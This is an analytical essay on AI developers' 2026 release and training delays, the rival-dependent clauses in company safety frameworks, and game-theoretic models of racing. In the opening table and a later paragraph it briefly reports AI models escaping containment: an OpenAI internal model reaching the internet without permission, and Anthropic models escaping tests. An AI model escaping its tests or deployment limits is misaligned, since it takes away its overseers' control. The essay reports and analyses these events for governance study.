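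On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several of the company's own delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models it had already built, because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. Separately, it had delayed building its next model by postponing pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

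| Delay | What the company held back | Stated reason | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model had reached the internet without permission | No date reported |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | The classifiers improve |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | More testing, monitoring and controls needed | No date reported |
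| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | Better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended | January at the earliest |

News reports tended to pick one of the delays or merge them. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the release delay, while the Associated Press story on ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), led with the training delay. Both were accurate but incomplete. Johnson quoted Amodei's passage on the release pause correctly but applied the six weeks to it, which would lead a reader to expect the new models to go on sale in January. Amodei gave no release date. The pause withdrew nothing from customers, who could keep using Fable 5.2.

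The release pause is the closest parallel to the April decision. As in April, Anthropic held back finished models for lack of safeguards while OpenAI was selling strong models of its own. Anthropic also stood to gain less publicity this time, because Amodei mentioned the pause in a long essay on legislation and, in the passage Johnson quotes, did not name the models. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence that Anthropic's restraint continued after it opened Fable 5 to the public. But the account's vagueness makes it hard to check. Outsiders never knew the original launch dates, so they can't tell how long Anthropic waited or whether the models were otherwise ready for sale.

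The pretraining delay is not a release decision, and Anthropic will lose nothing visible until its next model arrives later than it might have. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't verify that Anthropic had planned to start in November. Other measures would be harder to fake. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, and staff would soon tell the press if that were false. Anthropic had also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of employees, so they may be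 able to confirm what happened.

Amodei stressed that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the pretraining delay, whereas OpenAI's delay in September followed an incident. Acting before anything goes wrong is usually better evidence of a safety culture than acting afterwards, when a company may have little choice. But the contrast is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's models were among those that had escaped from tests over the summer, and its managers knew about both companies' problems.

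Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. The months since April include examples of each. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, hurried the release of Fable 5 a week after saying that the safeguards did not exist, and then had to take the model offline.

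Amodei hoped that the delays would encourage other companies to do the same. Later that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They also proposed common safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Lotz's account of the essay mentions no new delay at OpenAI. OpenAI had already postponed training in September, before Anthropic did, so the order of events doesn't support the idea that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example. Amodei also announced an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. A rival could easily copy that rule, but in the first days of December it was too early to tell whether any would.

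## Written rules about rivals, and models of racing

The 14-day rule that Amodei announced in November applies to Anthropic whatever its competitors do. Most written rules on AI safety depend more on what rivals do. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all allow a company to do less about a danger when its rivals are doing less. The companies usually defend this by pointing to marginal risk, arguing that one company's restraint prevents little harm once a dangerous ability is on the market. Critics answer that such rules stop restraining companies just when competitive pressure makes restraint difficult. Simple models of competing companies help show how both sides can be right.

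### OpenAI's clause on other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section called "Marginal risk" about what OpenAI may do if another company builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could raise the risk of severe harm everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another company has done this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that field, provided it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares evidence that they are.

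OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism. If every developer followed the third condition, none could undercut the others, since each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rest. The problem arises when a rival has no such rule. If OpenAI's classifiers stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, the third condition would let OpenAI lower its rate to anything above 40%. Only the first condition would keep the rate higher, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

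Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before an ordinary release, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, considers how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and the "baseline risk from other deployments". That baseline covers other companies' models above the same threshold and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. A competitor's launch can therefore help make OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would then have no change in its requirements to announce, although it does promise to publish its reasons for major releases.

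*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to "Critical" models. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 7 August 2026 it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have "Critical" cyber abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" and still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

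In the meantime, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. But it still had not settled its rules for the most dangerous models, including any rule about rivals, when the first such model arrived.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is stricter on this point. The company wrote it in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, and it contains no clause on rivals' safeguards. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI may not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. The framework also measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. If that baseline moved with the market, each competitor's release would make the next model look less helpful to an attacker, and the industry could advance a long way without any single model counting as dangerous.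 With a fixed baseline, rivals can't change whether a model counts as dangerous, though they can still change what a company does about it.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some protections for the whole industry. Google DeepMind argues that these do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. The argument is strongest for security against theft. A thief who wants a powerful model will steal it from the developer with the weakest security, so expensive security at other companies protects their property more than the public. The argument is weaker for misuse classifiers, which at least stop a company's own customers from misusing its models.

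Meta's definition of danger depends partly on what its rivals have released. Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. A model doesn't meet the first condition if a rival's product already makes the same scenario possible. This is the opposite of a fixed baseline, and it suits a company that was publishing weights at the time, because it measures what a release adds to the tools people can already get. However, another company's careless launch could take a model out of Meta's highest category without Meta improving its safeguards.

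### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic began from the opposite position. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed the protections required at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did, although it was never absolute. A footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

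Version 3, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, replaced the unilateral commitment with two lists: protections that Anthropic expects to achieve whatever others do, and recommendations for the industry that it hopes to advance but "cannot commit to following" alone.

The two lists are nearly the same for AI that could help with known biological weapons, but they differ for AI that could do the work of whole teams of researchers. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not misuse or steal the model, and for controls that would bind the company's own chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all its critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and published reports on the results. These are useful, but Anthropic could do all of them and still fall short of the industry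 standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives a collective action problem as the reason. The danger to society depends on all developers together. If one stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

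Defenders of the change also argue that tests often leave a company unable either to show that a model is safe or to convince outsiders that it is dangerous. A company that stopped alone in that position might persuade nobody and seem to have raised a false alarm. A rule fixed years in advance can also force staff to work on a protection that has since become less important than another.

These are serious arguments, but they apply to nearly every situation in which a pause would set the company back, and the old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold in those situations. Critics add that reports and outside reviews inform the public about a danger without obliging the company to give anything up. People also disagree about what the old promise was for. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a participant who had written in favour of such commitments said they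 were always meant to work through government policy, with escape clauses, and not through voluntary pauses. But the definition quoted in the same exchange includes the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", which an outsider could reasonably have taken at face value.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use rivals as an excuse. Anthropic must say so when it considers the absolute risk from a model significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief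 executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the risk report without the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

These rules concern catastrophic risks, and the policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. So when Anthropic argued in June that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market, it was arguing from marginal risk in an area where the approval rules did not clearly apply.

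A table in an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The first two rows concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
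| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table omits the hardest case, a close competitor with weak safeguards. The appendix requires nothing in that case, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Five days later it announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview, although no rule required it to. The company was more cautious in April than its policy required, but customers and regulators who want to predict what it will do next time can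 rely only on its judgment.

### Why a company can wait and then launch

An example with invented numbers illustrates the logic behind these clauses. Two companies have the same dangerous ability. The first launch would cause harm of 100, and a second would add 20, because most attackers could already use the first product. Waiting costs a company 30 in lost revenue. Each company multiplies the harm its launch would cause by a weight for how much it cares about harm to others compared with its own revenue, and waits if the result is larger than 30.

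| Weight on harm | If nobody has launched | If the rival has launched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Launches (20 is below 30) | Launches (4 is below 30) |
| 0.5 | Waits (50 exceeds 30) | Launches (10 is below 30) |
| 1 | Waits (100 exceeds 30) | Launches (20 is below 30) |
| 1.6 | Waits (160 exceeds 30) | Waits (32 exceeds 30) |

A company with a weight of 0.5 looks responsible in the first column and opportunistic in the second, though its values are the same in both. The same is true of any weight between 0.3 and 1.5. A company keeps holding back after its rival launches only if its weight is above 1.5, which means it counts a dollar of harm to strangers as more than a dollar of lost revenue. An observer who sees a company wait and then follow its rival learns only that its weight is between 0.3 and 1.5, and the top of that range is five times the bottom.

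Expecting a rival to launch can affect a company's decision in the same way as an actual launch. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will soon launch anyway. Ignoring the weeks between the two launches, the company's own launch adds an average harm of 100 − 80*p*. If the company gives harm a weight of 0.5, the weighted harm falls below 30 when *p* is greater than one half. A company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to launch will therefore go first, even if it sincerely regrets doing so.

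If both companies have a weight of 0.5 and think this way, there are two stable outcomes. In one, both wait and each loses 30 in revenue. In the other, both launch and cause harm of 120, which each counts as a loss of 60. Both prefer to wait together, but each will launch if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the better outcome depends on each company being sure that the other will wait.

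Written rules could provide some of that assurance, depending on how they are worded. OpenAI may lower its requirements under the marginal-risk clause only after confirming that a rival has built or released such a model, so a rumour about the rival's plans is not enough. Anthropic's commitment to delay lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. That belief depends partly on a forecast of what competitors will have soon, so a nervous company could decide too early that its lead is gone.

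The figure of 20 for the second launch is reasonable if the rival's product is poorly guarded or its weights are public. But if the rival has effective safeguards, attackers can't get much from its product, and a second, unguarded product might add nearly the full 100. A competitor's launch alone therefore doesn't justify one's own. This is why OpenAI limits its clause to rivals without comparable safeguards, and why GPT-5.5's launch in April 2026 would not have made an unguarded Mythos Preview harmless. The cost of waiting also varies. It may rise as customers sign long contracts with the rival, or be close to zero for a company with no product to sell, such as Meta with its voice-cloning model. With a cost of 5 instead of 30, a company with a weight of 0.5 would keep waiting after the rival's launch.

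### One mistaken judgment among several companies

In the example, both companies know how much harm a launch would do. Real companies have to estimate it, and this creates a problem even if they are all equally careful. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

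The curse arises whenever several people can each take a step alone that none of them can undo. Suppose five companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so at least one company releases such a model about 67% of the time. To bring the joint risk down to 20%, each company would have to cut its own chance of error to about 4%.

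The first company to launch is usually the one that made the most optimistic estimate, which need not be the one that cares least. Outsiders who see only the launch can easily mistake an error of judgment for bad character. The two problems also make each other worse. Once one company has launched by mistake, the other four face the situation in the second column of the table, and those with weights below 1.5 will follow without making a mistake themselves.

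Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own estimate suggests. They can share their evidence before deciding, or defer to the group, for instance by majority vote. They can also correct for the fact that their decision makes a difference only when everyone else has held back, which is itself a sign that they may be wrong. If the five companies voted, a mistaken release would require at least three of them to be wrong, and the chance of one would fall from 67% to about 6%.

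The 67% figure is too high for real AI companies because it assumes they err independently, when in fact they read each other's research and hire each other's staff. If they all made exactly the same errors, the joint risk would be 20%. Deferring to the majority is also risky, because the majority may be wrong. In 2019 more than five groups had copied GPT-2, and most had held back their versions before Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs. This fits the unilateralist's curse, but the model turned out to be nearly harmless, so Gokaslan and Cohen were probably right about the danger.

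### A race in which safety costs time

Companies also decide how much effort to put into safety before they have anything to release. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

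Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, their enmity is 1, and the stronger team leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with any level just below 0.3, and it would prefer that chance of success to certain defeat. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the other team cannot overtake it even by abandoning safety, and this creates an 80% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were only 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4.

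More enmity, more teams and, surprisingly, more information all tend to increase the danger. Suppose that two teams with an enmity of 1 have abilities anywhere between 0 and 1, all equally likely. If neither team knows any ability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both know both abilities, the average lead is a third, so the average risk rises to two thirds. Teams that know they are close can see how much they would gain by cutting safety a little.

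These percentages are not forecasts, because the racing model has one finish line and one possible disaster, whereas AI companies launch new AI models every few months and a company that loses one round can win customers back in the next. The result about information is still troubling, because AI companies publish benchmark scores with every release. But that result concerns information about ability, while Anthropic's appendix depends on what companies can prove to each other about safety. A team that could show a rival that it was keeping its safety level high might be able to escape the race, though the racing model does not give teams a way to do that.

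The model also explains why a careful company might want to be in front, because a larger lead leaves more room for safety. The first row of Anthropic's appendix relies on this reasoning. But a company can use its lead only by letting others catch up, and its efforts to build that lead may make them speed up.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei believes competition can also push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described Anthropic's aim as building carefully while succeeding commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. Amodei also acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

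In the November essay, Amodei explains how the race to the top is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Responsible practices also attract talented people, and Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares these pressures to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because they are spread out and often implicit.

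In the two-company example, such rewards would reduce what a company loses by waiting. A company with a weight of 0.5 counts the harm from a second launch as 10, so it will wait if better hiring, customer loyalty and good publicity make up for more than 20 of the 30 it would otherwise lose. This makes the theory plausible, since no company's values have to improve, but the rewards must be large once a rival is selling.

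There is evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a framework is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a product, and companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment ten months later. Both faced the same competition, so this does not prove that one followed the other, but it is not what we would expect from a strong race to the top.

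The hiring mechanism is hard to check because the evidence comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits from the story. It probably works best for practices that candidates can see and competitors can easily copy. Job applicants can ask whether a company publishes its safety tests, but very few can judge whether it should have held a model back for another two months.

Critics of Anthropic make a more basic objection: if leading the field gives a company more influence over safety, then every advance at the frontier can count as a contribution to safety, and the company never has to stop. Amodei partly agrees. He writes in the November essay that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. He adds that the mechanism still works to some extent for a company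 that is not in front. That weakens the case for leading regardless of the consequences, since a company in second place could publish its methods and recruit on its principles while accelerating the field less.

By September, Amodei no longer thought setting an example was enough. The first essay proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', getting companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because it could not take the others alone. Some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult and needs government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures to change the labs' incentives.

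Both companies have therefore accepted the main lesson of the racing models, that agreement can achieve what good intentions cannot. But Anthropic's pause in releasing new models that autumn, which Eadicicco reported, went ahead without any agreement, so a company can still wait alone if it cares enough or loses little enough by waiting. The evaluators could provide the assurance missing from the two-company example by confirming to each company that the others are keeping their promises, but they can do this only for companies that give them access. A developer with a weight of 0.2 has no reason to join, and in the example its launch is enough to change what everyone else does.

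## What explains the differences: safety culture against the other explanations

Outsiders can't observe how much weight a company gives to harm to other people, so they infer it from launches. One launch is weak evidence, because at least five other factors can lead a company to choose the same release terms. Several cases together are better evidence, since an explanation that fits one case by luck will probably fail in others.

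| Case | Who restricted, and how | Who released more widely | How equal the capabilities were | What restraint cost | After the rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI: staged release | Two Brown University graduates: weights of a full-size copy | Nearly equal | Criticism, but no sales | OpenAI kept to its stages and published the full model more than two months later |
| Image generators, 2022 | OpenAI: waiting list. Google: no release | Stability AI: weights | Similar | Some sales for OpenAI, little for Google | OpenAI opened to everyone after 37 days. Google offered a very limited version |
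| Chatbots, 2022–23 | Google and Anthropic: no general access | OpenAI: general release | Probably similar, but outsiders couldn't test | Little for Google at first. For Anthropic, the chance to be first | Both opened within four months |
| Voice cloning, 2023–26 | Meta and Microsoft: no release. OpenAI: a few partners | ElevenLabs: general release | The restricted models needed shorter samples | Little for Meta and Microsoft, some customers for OpenAI | OpenAI still limited cloning almost four years later. Microsoft sold it, with checks, using other models |
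| Biological weapons, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: general release with extra safeguards | xAI: weak safeguards. OpenAI and Chinese companies: weights | Similar, with open models slightly behind on biology tests | Staff time and some blocked honest questions | The safeguards stayed. xAI added simple filters within a week of its own launch |
| Software flaws, April 2026 | Anthropic: about 50 partners | OpenAI: general release with filters | Close, but Anthropic's model was better against modern defences | Public sales, partly repaid in publicity | Anthropic released a guarded version after 47 days and kept the unguarded one for vetted users |
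| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI: about 20 partners, at the government's request | Anthropic: general release of Fable 5 | Unclear | Some weeks of sales | OpenAI planned a general release within weeks |
| New Claude models, autumn 2026 | Anthropic: no general release | OpenAI: strong models on sale | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic had given no end date by early December |

The costs are rough judgments, because companies rarely publish what a restriction cost them.

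### The six explanations against the cases

Unequal capability explains only some of these decisions. It fits the two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when no public model could match it. It also fits Anthropic's decision to keep selling the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 while restricting Mythos Preview. But it doesn't fit GPT-2 or the image generators, where others published models about as good as the restricted ones. The restricted voice models were ahead at first, but OpenAI kept its limits after competitors had caught up.

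The state of a company's safeguards explains the terms of a release better than it explains the timing. OpenAI widened access to voice cloning only with the consent check it had called for, and Anthropic began building its classifiers against biological misuse before it had a model that needed them. But other launches went ahead while safeguards were missing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 without a reliable detector, Google launched Bard over a reviewer's objections, and Fable 5 came out a week after Anthropic had described the necessary safeguards as still undeveloped. When OpenAI opened up access to DALL-E 2, it cited better filters but gave no figures, so that release could fit either pattern.

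Commercial position fits more of the cases than any other explanation, which is partly a reason to be suspicious of it. Google held back its own chatbot while releasing it threatened search advertising, then hurried once a competitor's chatbot became the greater threat. Meta withheld a voice model that it had no business selling. When a large market was at stake, as with image generators, chatbots and Mythos-class models, the companies that had restricted access but hoped to sell to the public widened it within four months of a rival's launch. But a cynic can explain any decision this way, calling a restriction publicity and a release greed, so the explanation is only useful if it rules some behaviour out. If it means that companies loosen restrictions when rivals start taking their customers, it fails for OpenAI's voice cloning, where ElevenLabs took customers for years. It also fits Anthropic's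 release in June 2026 much better than its restriction in April.

Honest disagreement about risk explains the differences most convincingly when the two sides' stated reasons conflict on matters of fact. In 2019 OpenAI and the makers of Grover and OpenGPT-2 disagreed about whether a delay would protect anyone, and in April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether a short list of defenders could protect everyone else. The biology cases also fit this explanation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached nearly the same conclusion about the danger within three months and released on similar terms despite their different businesses. xAI fits less well, since Elon Musk had warned of AI's dangers for years and his company still launched Grok 4 with hardly any protection.

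If companies differ because they judge the evidence differently, their release terms should also grow more alike as evidence comes in. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had tiers of verified access for security work. They may have become more alike because both learned from the same attacks and tests, or because Anthropic gave in to pressure from customers.

Government pressure played a part in only a few of these decisions, all from 2026, but it is the easiest explanation to confirm because requests and orders have dates. It explains OpenAI's short list for GPT-5.6 Sol and the weeks when Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline. An observer should look for an official request before concluding anything about a company's values. Since June 2026, finding no request has been weaker evidence that none was made, because the government did not publish its order to Anthropic.

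OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were each more cautious in some cases than in others. If safety culture were the main cause, each company would have been about equally cautious every time. OpenAI was the restrictive company with GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and voice cloning, and the permissive one with ChatGPT and GPT-5.5. In the summer of 2025, it guarded ChatGPT agent closely but published the weights of gpt-oss. Google withheld Imagen and then rushed Bard. Microsoft withheld one voice model and published another the following year.

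Anthropic has been more consistently cautious than OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. It kept Claude to itself in 2022, delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for more tests, restricted Mythos Preview and paused new releases in autumn 2026. But it also released Claude 3 Opus as a market leader, dropped its unilateral promise to pause and rushed Fable 5. Much of the evidence for its caution also comes from its own accounts. xAI has fairly consistently shown less caution, with weak filters on Grok 4 and instant voice cloning, although its later protections against biological misuse were much better. Safety culture therefore seems to explain the difference between Anthropic and xAI fairly well, but the changing behaviour of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft rather poorly.

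A company's staff also changes. Jack Clark, who defended the staged release of GPT-2, later moved to Anthropic. OpenAI's caution in 2019 may reflect people who have since left as much as it reflects the company that released GPT-5.5.

### How far one decision should move a reader

Invented numbers can show how much a reader can learn from a restriction. Suppose 100 companies have a strong safety culture and 100 have an ordinary one, and that 80 of the strong companies and 40 of the ordinary ones would restrict a certain dangerous model. If a company picked at random restricts the model, it is one of these 120. Since 80 of the 120 are strong, the probability that the company has a strong culture rises from 50% to 67%.

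Now suppose the safeguards for this model don't work yet, and everybody in the industry knows it. Nearly every company would then hold the model back, say 90 of the strong ones and 80 of the ordinary ones. Holding it back would raise the probability that a company is strong to only 53%, because 90 of the 170 companies that do so are strong. A reader who can't tell whether the safeguards work, and considers the two situations equally likely, should put the probability at about 59%.

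The result also depends on how common strong cultures are to begin with. If only one company in five had one, a restriction in the first situation would raise the probability of a strong culture from 20% to 33%, and the company would still more likely be an ordinary one.

A company's response to a rival's launch can be more informative than its first decision. In the next table, the same 80 strong and 40 ordinary companies all restrict the model at first, but some stop restricting it once a competitor is selling a similar one.

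| What the company does | Strong culture (out of 100) | Ordinary culture (out of 100) | Probability of a strong culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at once | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Restricts, then follows its rival | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Restricts, and continues after the rival's launch | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A company that restricts a capability and then follows its rival in releasing it is only slightly more likely to have a strong safety culture than a company we know nothing about. Google and Anthropic did this with their first chatbots, and OpenAI did it with DALL-E 2 if Stable Diffusion prompted the wider release. A company can also release at once and still have a strong culture. In the first row, a quarter of the companies that do so have one, perhaps because they worked on safeguards early or judged that defenders needed the model.

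Two restrictions in a row would also bring the probability to 80%, but only if they were independent, and often they are not. If a company restricts two models because it has no product to build on either, the second decision has the same cause as the first and adds almost no evidence.

In real cases these percentages have to be estimated, and people who disagree about Anthropic or OpenAI mostly disagree about the estimates. Someone who thinks an ordinary company would almost never have restricted Mythos Preview will see the decision as strong evidence of safety culture, while someone who thinks any company short of safeguards and eager for attention would have restricted it will see very little evidence.

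### What makes a decision more telling

A restriction is good evidence of a safety culture when few ordinary companies would have chosen it. The most obvious reason not to choose it is high cost, but that is often hard to establish, even for the company itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and a 7% rise from that value is about $100 billion.

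Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or they may have liked the idea of a careful company. They may also have been reacting to rumours, which Nolan mentions, that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. The rumours had circulated over the preceding weekend, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them. Whatever the reason for the rise, the loss that Anthropic expected when it made the decision is what counts as evidence of its values, and it could not have relied on the market's approval. But the rise does mean we cannot assume that announcing restraint hurts a company.

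The staff transfers are a clearer sacrifice, because people who would otherwise have built the next model can't do both jobs, regardless of the share price. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that the next group of more than 100 included several senior leaders.

It also matters whether a rule required the decision. No rule did for Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's framework required strong safeguards on ChatGPT agent once the company had rated it "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's choice to give it that rating as a precaution therefore reveals more about its safety culture than the safeguards do.

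A company's reasons are more useful when it gives them before it knows the outcome, because outsiders can later compare its conduct with them. Anthropic's later conduct matches its April 2026 plan for testing its safeguards fairly well, as does OpenAI's with its 2024 conditions for voice cloning. Anthropic's explanation for holding back the first Claude is less useful because the company gave it only when it released the model.

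Two decisions are probably the best evidence about the companies' safety cultures, considering together what each decision cost, whether rules required it, the reasons given and how long it lasted. One is Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, which was costly and voluntary but lasted in full for less than seven weeks after OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5. The other is OpenAI's limit on voice cloning, which probably cost less but has lasted for years. This slightly complicates the usual reading of April 2026, because OpenAI looked less cautious that month but provides one of the best examples of lasting restraint.

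### Restraint that nobody announces

All of these cases are public, which distorts the comparison. A company that builds a dangerous model and keeps it secret looks the same from outside as one that never built it. OpenAI had its voice model for more than a year before it announced the cloning preview. Until Anthropic disclosed the first Claude, only the company and its circle could have counted it as a case of restraint. The pause of autumn 2026 might have passed for an ordinary gap between products if Amodei had not written about it.

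Companies also choose whether to announce a restriction. One that wants attention has a reason to publicise its restraint, while one that is only worried about misuse may prefer silence, since a warning can tempt people to copy the model. In the invented example, suppose that only half of the 80 strong companies that restrict the model announce it, while all 40 ordinary ones do because they restricted it for publicity. The public then hears of 40 restrictions by strong companies and 40 by ordinary ones, so an announced restriction is no evidence of culture. The true proportions are unknown, but the example explains why people have suspected since GPT-2 that such announcements are marketing, and why that suspicion is so hard to answer.

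A second distortion is that choosing cases in which companies differed makes them look more different than they usually are. This selection leaves out the times when all the leading companies released a model on similar terms or all held one back. The biology cases partly correct for this, because three of the companies in them behaved much alike.

Journalists and evaluators can recover some of the missing cases. The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet became known through interviews, and is more useful evidence than many announcements because Anthropic was not advertising it at the time. Evaluators who work inside a company could find out how many launches it postponed and why, and how many objections its managers overruled.

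### Evidence that does not come from launches

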